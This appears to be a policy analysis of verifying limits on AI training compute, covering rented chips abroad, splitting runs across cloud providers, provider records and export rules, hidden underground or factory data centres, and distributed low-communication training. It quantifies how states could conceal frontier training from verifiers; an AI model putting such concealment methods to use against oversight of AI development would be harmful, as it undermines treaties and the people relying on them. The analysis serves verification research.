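Estimates of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad are uncertain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, cites reports that they may be renting 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%, which implies about 1.1 million H100e without the rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses estimated demand to put the total at about 2.8 million H100e, in which case the rented chips would be closer to a quarter of it. If the 670,000 figure is right, the rented chips alone could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two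 and a half days, and a satellite survey of China would miss all of them. A survey of Japan and Malaysia would find the buildings, but analysts would attribute the computing to the wrong state.

The American government has had trouble following these rentals too, although it has excellent satellites and an American company designs the chips. In August 2026, one of its agencies was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew attention to the practice.

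### Jobs split among several providers

A customer could also divide a run among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid having them reported. In the simplest version, the parts run in sequence, each continuing to train the model from where the previous part stopped. Seferis and Fist consider this the most economical version because the computation barely changes. The parts can also run at the same time and exchange updates, but this depends on how well training works between distant sites.

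Splitting the 84-day run across sites makes outside observation even less useful. Ten sites the size of Omaha could complete it using about 1% of the chips at each.

Cloud providers are better placed than remote observers to notice training on their hardware. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers check customers' identities and report large training jobs to a central body, using a code instead of each customer's name. The body could then add up one customer's jobs across all providers. Because a developer usually wants a new model within about 18 months, Seferis and Fist count the scheme as a success if evasion would take three years or more, by which time frontier models would have advanced.

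They conclude that detection is probably feasible, partly because they assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. If providers report every job of 10^25 FLOP or more, a customer needs more than ten unreported jobs to reach 10^26 FLOP. With fewer than ten providers, at least one must host two or more of those jobs. That provider can catch the customer if its identity checks show that the accounts belong to the same customer.

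The argument is much weaker for a strict limit. Hundreds of companies could probably host a job that needs 170 H100e, and a central body would have to collect reports on many ordinary jobs to find the few that belonged together.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less optimistic about jobs that run at the same time. They think providers might detect them from the volume of data leaving a group of chips and the internet addresses it goes to, but that this will be hard unless providers share information. The machines that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the public internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic to recognise. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already proposed that providers share information to identify customers who spread their purchases.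 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks was moving too slowly to address the risk.

### What providers can see

Cloud providers know a lot about their customers because they have to send bills and keep the machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes what they collect, based on their privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Record | Do providers hold it? | Can a customer distort it? |
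|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips reserved, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No, by design | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most useful of these for verifying a limit on FLOP. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days could have performed at most about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even at the chips' full 8-bit speed. The provider can therefore rule out a 10^25 FLOP run from the invoice alone. Satellite images can at best give an upper bound for a whole site rather than for a single customer.

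An invoice can show that a customer rented enough chips for a prohibited run, but not that the customer trained a model, so providers would have to rely on other signs. *Governing Through the Cloud* expects a frontier training run to show a steady load, distinctive traffic between chips and little traffic to the internet. Programs trained on records from a research cluster identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. The paper argues that this accuracy is unlikely to carry over to commercial clouds, where hardware and software vary more. It adds that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. Providers could reduce such mistakes by asking customers to declare their jobs in advance and following up on doubtful cases.

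### Reporting duties in 2025 and 2026

Governments have done little to require such reports. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of customers who train AI models on their servers. Shah and Feldman describe the proposal as effectively dead.

The main new duty comes from export control. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Data centres already providing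 such services have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Customers just below it would need about six years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 22 days to reach 10^24. The rule is therefore strict enough for frontier training but too lax to enforce a ban at the lower level in the draft treaty. It also partly addresses splitting across data centres, because those that share resources over a network count as one.

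The licence requirement does not cover recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Someone will have to check that a customer who claims this exception is really running such a system, and satellites could not help with that.

BIS regulated the chips partly because its power over rentals is unclear. According to IAPS, BIS has advised since 2009 that cloud services fall outside its authority. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access when it announced a Senate bill to change this. IAPS notes that the Senate bill covers customers who rent bare machines but leaves out managed services on which the same customers could train a model. The House of Representatives passed a broader version.

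Customers can also react faster than regulators. A week before the rule took effect, Chinese companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity outside China because they expected tighter restrictions, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### Whether records could replace observation

The case for relying on records is that a small number of companies own most large clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that regulators could therefore oversee many AI developers through a few cloud providers, as they oversee bank customers through banks. It adds that there are far fewer such providers than banks. The paper also proposes the same duties for companies that use their own chips, such as Meta, so that a developer could not escape them by calling its use internal.

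This argument seems persuasive for a government that regulates its own companies, but much weaker between rival states. Someone inside the arrangement chooses or is obliged to hand over the records, so they do not meet the definition of outside observation. A state that wanted to hide a training run could also order its providers to alter them. Scher and Thiergart assume that a single actor may be coordinating all of a cloud provider's apparently separate customers, which would defeat a scheme that depends on telling customers apart. At a site like Omaha, where the provider may also be the developer, the company keeping the records would be the one under suspicion.

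Renting chips abroad is a partial exception. If Tencent trained a prohibited model on chips in Japan, a Japanese company would hold the billing records, and the Japanese government could demand them without asking China. Other states would trust these records more than records from a provider under Chinese control. An agreement could require every state that hosts foreign customers to report the chips those customers reserve, but this would not cover training runs in a developer's own country.

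Providers' records also cover only the chips that providers disclose. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. The exporters' paperwork lists other destinations for those chips. Some may now be in ordinary commercial clouds, but a state that wanted to train in secret could put smuggled chips in a site that isn't in any provider's records.

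## Underground and disguised facilities

Smuggled chips still need a building, a power supply and a way to get rid of heat. A state trying to hide them from satellites could dig a site into a mountain or put it inside a working factory. Either way, analysts would lose most of the features they use to recognise a data centre, such as rows of chillers and a large new roof. The site would still give off heat, and a new one would also show marks of construction.

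### The heat of a buried site

Rock cannot absorb a large site's heat for long. In 100 days, a 100 MW site gives off enough heat to warm about 20 million cubic metres of rock by 20°C. But heat travels only about 3 metres into rock in that time, so halls with 50,000 square metres of walls, floors and ceilings would store less than 1% of it. Nearly all the heat has to leave in air or water. If the air or water only warms up, the flow needed is:

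flow = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

A 100 MW site cooled by air that warms by 15°C needs about 5,500 cubic metres of air a second. Water cooling needs a much smaller flow, because water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same temperature rise. Both flows rise in proportion to the site's power.

| How the heat leaves | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW | What shows outside |
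|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air warmed by 15°C | 550 m³ a second | 5,500 m³ a second | 55,000 m³ a second | Large openings, fans, warm exhaust |
| Evaporation | 360 tonnes a day | 3,600 tonnes a day | 36,000 tonnes a day | Cooling towers, plumes in cold weather, a water supply |
| River or sea water warmed by 10°C | 0.24 m³ a second | 2.4 m³ a second | 24 m³ a second | Intake and outlet works, sometimes a patch of warm water |

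Air cooling is the hardest to hide at 100 MW. At 10 metres a second, the exhaust needs about 550 square metres of openings, roughly the area of ten two-lane road tunnels, and the intake needs as much again. In winter, snow may melt around the outlets. A 10 MW site needs only one tunnel-sized opening for exhaust and one for intake, and a large underground mine may already move a similar amount of air, several hundred cubic metres a second.

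Evaporative cooling needs much less air than dry cooling, but its towers usually stand in the open. The water for a 100 MW site would fill about 120 tanker lorries a day, so the site would need a pipeline or a well. A 10 MW site would need a pipe that carries about 4 litres a second.

Cooling with water from a river, lake or the sea leaves the least visible evidence, because the pipes can run underground and there are no towers. The warm outflow might still show in a thermal image. If a 100 MW site released its water at the surface of a river flowing at half a metre a second, and the warm layer were a metre deep, the warm patch would be about 50 metres wide by the time it had cooled to 1°C above the rest of the river. That is half the width of a Landsat thermal pixel, but about 14 pixels for a camera with SatVu's resolution. For a 10 MW site, the patch would be about 5 metres wide.

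Releasing the water at depth weakens the signal further. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of coastal water by dividing a site's heat output by the heat capacity of the water flowing past it. By this method, 100 MW spread over a width of 100 metres and a depth of 10 metres, in a current of 0.1 metres a second, warms the water by about 0.25°C, which is less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C in even the calmer ocean basins. Heat builds up in still water, and they calculate that a 150 MW site in a lake could warm the surface by 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer.

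A buried 100 MW site that shows little on the surface therefore has to be near a large supply of water. A river must carry at least 24 cubic metres a second to take the site's heat and warm by less than 1°C after mixing. Analysts could limit a search to tunnels near large rivers, deep lakes and coasts, though in many countries that would still leave many sites to check.

### Spoil, tunnels and power lines

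An underground site is much easier to see while it is being dug than once it is finished. At about 200 square metres per megawatt, the density that Koopmanschap and Barten use, a 100 MW site needs 20,000 square metres of halls. If the halls are 8 metres high, workers have to remove 160,000 cubic metres of rock, plus perhaps 25,000 for a 500-metre access tunnel. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the spoil would come to about 280,000 cubic metres, or 18,500 lorry loads of 15 cubic metres each.

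As an underground site gets smaller, the amount of spoil falls proportionally less than the heat output, because even a small site needs an access tunnel. A 10 MW site would produce about 60,000 cubic metres of spoil. Piled 5 metres deep, it would cover 1.2 hectares, or 120 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Tunnel entrances, haul roads and workers' camps would also show, but analysts would need sharper images to recognise them.

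The Open Nuclear Network, cited by Wasil and colleagues, used commercial images to find new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. But its analysts knew where to look, and tunnels at a nuclear test site have an obvious possible purpose. Elsewhere, excavated earth and tunnel entrances could just as well belong to a mine, a railway or a hydroelectric scheme.

Other instruments can detect cavities, but most have to be close:

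- **Radar satellites** can measure the ground sinking above a shallow tunnel in soft soil. Hard rock above a deep hall barely moves.
- **Seismometers** can record the blasting. A typical blast in a tunnel uses a few hundred kilograms of explosive, thousands of times less than a one-kiloton nuclear test, so the instruments usually have to be within tens of kilometres. Mines and quarries also blast regularly.
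- **Gravity meters** can detect the missing rock from directly above. The halls of the 100 MW site, 200 metres down, would weaken gravity at the surface by about 70 parts in a billion, and a good portable meter can measure about 10. For a 10 MW site the change would be only about 7. From an orbit 400 kilometres up, the signal would be 4 million times weaker than at the surface.

Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to look for underground construction, but these methods may not distinguish a data centre from anything else underground. A verifier without access to the territory could use radar satellites and perhaps distant seismometers, but neither seems likely to find a deep hall in hard rock.

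Power lines are a weaker sign of smaller sites. One buried cable at 20,000 volts could supply 10 MW, while 100 MW normally needs a high-voltage line and a substation. A site could generate its own power instead, and Scher and Thiergart suggest a state could do this covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. But this would make the heat harder to hide. A reactor typically gives off two or three times as much heat as the electricity it produces, so a buried 100 MW site with its own reactor would have to get rid of 300 to 400 MW of heat in total.

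### Data centres already inside mountains

Building in an old mine avoids the spoil problem, because miners removed the rock years ago. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway opened in 2017 in a former mine beside a fjord. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* describes 75 underground halls with 120,000 square metres of floor and room for up to 200 MW. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports that the site's grid connection now supplies 80 MW, up from 20 MW, through the regional 132,000-volt network.

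At the Lefdal data centre, most of the equipment that Epoch AI counts at surface sites is inside the mountain. The operator put the new transformers in separate halls to protect them from intruders and drones, which is a lawful reason to hide equipment. The news site BeBeez reports that 12 heat exchangers use cold fjord water and can remove a combined 90 MW of heat. Removing that much heat takes a little over 2 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. The system uses no fresh water, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Lefdal Mine Data Center* (2026), so there are no evaporative cooling towers and no plumes. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports that the site has one way in and out.

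An analyst with only satellite images could therefore see an entrance, some traffic and perhaps a power line, but would have no basis for estimating capacity. The capacity could be large. Lefdal Mine Datacenter describes a single hall designed for 10 MW of liquid-cooled computing at 300 kilowatts per rack, or only about 33 racks. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects that an above-ground site at Narvik, also in Norway and one of the most efficient planned AI sites, will have 265,000 H100e on 92 MW of IT power by the end of 2026, or about 2,900 per megawatt. With chips like those, the 80 MW now connected at Lefdal could support roughly 200,000 H100e.

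China's best-known underground data centre is Tencent's in Guizhou province. The South China Morning Post describes a 51-hectare site with five cave-like entrances and more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels inside a hill 100 metres high. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) says the site can hold 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in the tunnels, and looks like an ordinary green hillside from a distance. At 300 to 500 watts each, which is typical of ordinary servers, those in the tunnels would draw about 15 to 25 MW. Liquid-cooled AI racks could fit several times that load into the same space.

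Neither site was secret. Lefdal's owners announced it two years before it opened, and Tencent released pictures of its plans. These cases show that engineers can build and cool data centers of tens of megawatts inside a mountain. They are weaker evidence that a state could keep the construction secret, because neither company tried to. Tencent's choice to put five-sixths of the servers on the surface suggests that tunnelling costs more, although a state that valued secrecy could afford it.

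### Data centres under water

An undersea site would be easy to cool but difficult in other respects. China's Highlander runs modules about 35 metres deep off Hainan, according to Teague and colleagues, and opened a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Neither optical nor radar satellites can detect an underwater site in operation. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, but a coastal state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres, so microphones outside them may be too far from a site near the shore. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same pitch.

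An underwater data centre would be difficult to build and repair. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and technicians fix many such faults by reseating or cleaning cables by hand. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large site needs. Analysts can use satellites to monitor these ships and the few shipyards able to build the hulls. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an industrial building than underwater.

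### How outsiders found Iran's underground plants

Iran's uranium enrichment sites are the closest precedent for a state building something underground that others wanted to find. Work on the main plant at Natanz began around 2001. The public learned of it in August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, named the site at a press conference. Some governments may have known earlier. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite images and identified the site as a probable enrichment plant. Builders had not yet covered the huge halls with earth. The images were good evidence, but they were published after the opposition group had told the public where to look.

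Iran's plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, stayed out of public view until September 2009. Iran declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency that month, and days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced they knew of it. Satellite images the agency later obtained showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. American officials said their intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. The officials did not disclose how much of the evidence came from satellites and how much from spies or intercepted messages.

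At Fordow, signs of tunnelling were visible at least three years before the site was announced, but it took time to establish what the tunnels were for. A verifier looking for hidden data centres would face the same difficulty and might have less time, because a training run can finish within weeks of the chips arriving. Heat would help more than it did in Iran, because a data centre large enough to matter under an agreement would probably need 10 MW or more. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need a few megawatts at most.

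A third site shows that satellites can track construction when analysts already know the location. After an explosion at Natanz in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build a new centrifuge assembly hall in the mountains nearby. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation followed the work. They used Orbital Insight software to count vehicles at the main site's car park and at the construction base in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. They dated the start of work to between 30 August and 14 September 2020, and found nine times as many vehicles three months later.

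The number of vehicles fell in the spring of 2021. The researchers also saw hardened roads and a new car park, and judged that builders had mostly finished the structure and might complete the hall in 18 to 24 months. Their assessment was too optimistic, since satellite images from 2023 still showed digging. Vehicle counts dated the start of work to within about two weeks but were a poor guide to progress inside the mountain.

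The method also depends on a short list of sites. James Crawford, the founder of Orbital Insight, estimated that it would take 8 million analysts to examine images of the whole Earth every day. Software can do much of that work, but it would flag every busy construction site.

### Inside a working factory

A data centre hidden in a factory or power station would need no tunnelling, and the host site would already have a large power supply and a reason to give off heat. Teague and colleagues think this is easier to do covertly than building underground, because equipment can arrive with ordinary deliveries and extra staff would not stand out. They add that such a site may be easier to find than an underground one once it is running. Wasil and colleagues list a power station as a possible host, since the electricity would not have to cross the public grid.

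How well an industrial site can hide a data centre depends on their relative sizes. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW. A 10 MW data centre would add little more than 1% to that, an 80 MW one would add 10%, and a 1 GW one would more than double it. A coal-fired station that produces 1 GW of electricity gives off more than 1 GW of waste heat, mostly through its cooling system, so a 10 MW data centre would add less than 1%. The station's output normally varies by more than that, and no thermal satellite could measure the difference.

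Power station owners have already openly installed large numbers of computers in their stations. For example, from 2020 Greenidge Generation mined bitcoin at its gas-fired station in New York State, using the station's own electricity.

A disused factory gives much less cover. When xAI put its first Colossus cluster in one, the chillers and gas turbines had to go outside, where they were visible from above. A working plant could hide a data centre better if it had spare cooling capacity. Otherwise, analysts with older images might notice new cooling towers or chillers at a plant whose output had not grown. Comparing images in this way is probably the best outside check for a data centre hidden in a factory, but it works only if someone is watching that plant.

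Declared data centres are the most convenient places to hide chips, because chips, cooling and heavy power use are expected there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips hidden among others in a declared server room, in an area that supposedly contains no chips, or in a secret room. It proposes that inspectors compare the building with its design documents. Outside observers would have little chance of noticing the hidden chips, because estimates of IT power are too rough to reveal an extra 10 MW at a declared 100 MW site.

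### At what size hiding becomes implausible

Many proposals for AI agreements assume, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues, that large-scale computing is hard to hide because it needs so much physical equipment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) applies this argument to individual sites, saying that most chips are in data centres the size of small cities that use a whole power station's output. It explains a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to put all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

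Scher and Thiergart reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they consider smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide such a cluster, and could fairly easily conceal the extra cooling that distinguishes it from an ordinary data centre.

The 98.5% figure conflicts less with this than it appears to, because it depends on chip makers' customer records as well as building size. The remaining 1.5% could also be a lot of computing. A reader's comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that China, with a year's preparation, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing before the United States had unambiguous evidence. Out of a world total of about 34 million H100e, that is 34,000 to 480,000 H100e. The smaller amount could complete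 a 10^26 FLOP run in about seven weeks and the larger in less than four days. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve slowly. The scenario behind it restricts algorithmic progress, but outsiders cannot observe that progress.

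The table compares three sizes of hidden site, using 1,000 H100e per megawatt for the lower figure and Narvik's 2,900 for the higher.

| IT power | H100e | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Spoil if newly dug | Where it could plausibly escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 to 29,000 | 58 to 167 days | 60,000 m³ | Many mines, factories and declared data centres |
| 100 MW | 100,000 to 290,000 | 6 to 17 days | 280,000 m³ | An old mine beside deep water, a power station, a very large smelter |
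| 1 GW | 1 to 2.9 million | 14 to 40 hours | 2.4 million m³ | Hardly anywhere |

The claim that a site is too large to hide is convincing at 1 GW. Such a site would have to warm 24 cubic metres of water a second, and very few industrial plants are big enough to disguise it. Its construction workers might also reveal it, and there would be many of them. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, a comparable above-ground project, needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years.

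A state that already had the chips could probably run a 10 MW underground or disguised facility for years without outsiders identifying it from images, especially in a building or mine that existed before the agreement. The state would still have to keep its staff quiet.

The 100 MW case is the hardest to judge. Lefdal shows that the engineering is possible, but few places have the necessary space, water and power, and analysts could check many of them for new construction. A state that began building after an agreement took effect would run a serious risk of being noticed, but one that had already prepared a mine or a power station might go undetected. The claim that frontier-scale computing is too large to hide therefore seems sound for single sites above a few hundred megawatts, but increasingly doubtful below 100 MW.

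Newer chips would also make a small hidden site more useful. If performance per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 a year, an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a 10 MW site refitted after three years would have about four times its original computing capacity.

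## Training spread over many small sites

A state that could not hide one large site might divide the same chips among many small ones. Until recently this would have made a large training run impractical, because chips training one model together had to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Since 2023, researchers have developed low-communication training, in which distant groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally. It now works for medium-sized models, but it is less clear how well it would work for the largest ones or how much it would undermine an agreement.

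### Why chips usually sit together

The usual way to divide training among groups of chips is data parallelism. Each group holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of examples, and works out how each weight should change. The groups average these changes, called gradients, and all apply the same average, so their copies stay identical. The gradients contain one number for every weight, so after each batch the groups have to exchange as much data as the model contains.

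Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home internet connections. At 32 bits per weight, sending and receiving the gradients for one update moves about 43 trillion bits, which would take about eight days on a connection that uploads 60 million bits a second. Training took about 235,000 updates, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years. Links between servers in a modern data centre are thousands of times faster, which is why developers put their chips in one building or in a few neighbouring ones.

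### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") makes the exchanges rare. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a way of training on data that has to stay on many people's own devices. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. The cycle has five steps:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
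2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find its total change.
4. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, along with some of the momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

The average in step 4 is:

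average change = (1/M) × sum over the M groups of (old weights − that group's new weights)

With H set to 500, the groups communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Later versions also compress the changes before sending them.

Douillard and his co-authors tested DiLoCo with eight groups and a model of 150 million weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computing and data. Ordinary training that used the same computing for eight times as many small updates did better, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model they tested had 400 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

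The method loses efficiency as groups are added, because each copy moves in a slightly different direction between exchanges and the average of these moves is worse than any one group's best step. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one group to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times the FLOP of a single cluster to produce an equally good model. The loss seems to be smaller for larger models.

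### From DiLoCo to Covenant-72B

The original method still needs a fast link for the short time when all the groups exchange their changes at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) avoids this by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging one at a time while training continues. Together with rounding each number to 4 bits, this cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with data parallelism.

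In the streaming version, all groups still must advance together, so one slow or broken group holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that requirement. Each group trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives less weight to groups that have done less work. The groups can use different generations of chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight independent groups kept 88% of the computing useful, against 58% for ordinary training that continued with fewer chips after each failure. Models with up to 9 billion weights trained this way matched ordinarily trained models on standard tests.

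*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a larger demonstration, in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It also reports a simulation of eight data centres in which ordinary training needed 198 gigabits a second and the new method needed 0.84. The method's tolerance of failures may matter as much to a verifier as its low bandwidth, because closing one site would slow such a run without stopping it.

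Google controls all its sites, whereas several start-ups train models on chips that volunteers or paid contributors connect over the ordinary internet. Kryś and colleagues propose calling the first arrangement "distributed" and the second "decentralised". A state training in secret would direct every site, so its training would be distributed, but the start-ups have published the best evidence on small sites with slow links.

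The largest published run of this kind by total computing produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Contributors trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and on average about 17 sites contributed to each round. At least 70 contributors took part over the run. Anyone could join, and a program scored each site's updates and rejected poor ones.

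Each round had 20 minutes of training (30 steps) followed by about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Communication was this short because the updates were heavily compressed. Of every 4,096 numbers in an update, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This cut 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The site kept what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's update, so little information was permanently lost.

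The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each site would have been just large enough to need registering under the draft, which covers clusters above 16 H100e.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in data and training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and better data since then could hide a loss of quality from the slow links. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes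 that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a little old-fashioned now. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence that training over the internet works at this scale, but weaker evidence that the slow links do not reduce the model's quality.

Some runs have involved more weights than Covenant-72B but much less training. The company 0G says that DiLoCoX, a training framework from June 2025, handled a model with 107 billion weights. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* a 2026 run with 100 billion weights on 48 single A100 chips in five American data centres. Each chip held only part of the model, so no site needed enough memory for all of it. The chips trained at about 65% of the speed of equivalent chips in one place. The run was a test of the engineering and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, without producing a useful model. It used roughly 7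 × 10^20 FLOP, about a 700th of Covenant-72B's total.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described plans to train a trillion-weight model on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B. Nobody seems to have reported its completion. Research on the method also continues at small scale. For example, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), tested on models of up to about a billion weights, lets groups' copies of the model differ slightly to reduce communication.

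Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, because sites can generate practice answers separately and send back only the results. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate answers for its INTELLECT-2 model, and Epoch AI reports that generating the answers took four times as much computing as learning from them. A run made up largely of reinforcement learning would probably lose less from being spread out than the figures for DiLoCo suggest.

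Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the size of training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest training runs. The internet runs still used only about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models, and at those rates would need about five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to do so this decade. That forecast is reasonable for start-ups, but it is a weak guide to what a state could do, because a state would not need to recruit anyone and might already own the chips.

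### Sites of 16 H100e

In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asks how large a model a developer could train if every site stayed within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e. The simulated sites communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second.

The developer has 740 days. That limit comes from an argument that a very long run is pointless if a later start with better chips, methods and funding would overtake it:

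longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

The rates are continuous, so growth of 50% a year counts as ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow progress to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which gives a limit of about two years. At today's rates it would be about four and a half months.

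Some of the computing is wasted, and the simulation multiplies four factors to find what is left:

equivalent compute = operations performed × interval × compression × averaging × splitting

- **Interval** is the loss from training apart between exchanges, about 2% to 10%.
- **Compression** is the loss from sending shortened updates, about 1% on the evidence of Covenant-72B.
- **Averaging** is the loss from combining many copies that have moved in different directions. It leaves between 15% and 90% of the computing useful, and is the largest loss in most of the simulated runs.
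- **Splitting** applies only when one copy of the model is divided between sites, which then have to send each other intermediate results over slow links.

The result is the amount of computing that a single cluster would need for the same training, but it still overstates how good the model would be. DeepMind's 2022 research on its Chinchilla model found that, for a given amount of computing, there is a best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. A site with 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, which limits the size of the model it can hold. A developer that keeps adding sites ends up training a model that is too small on far too much text. Rahman therefore multiplies by a further factor to get quality-adjusted compute, the computing that a well-balanced run in one place would need to match the model.

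| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Weights | Share left after the four losses | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 91 billion | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 160 billion | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 250 billion | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 180 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

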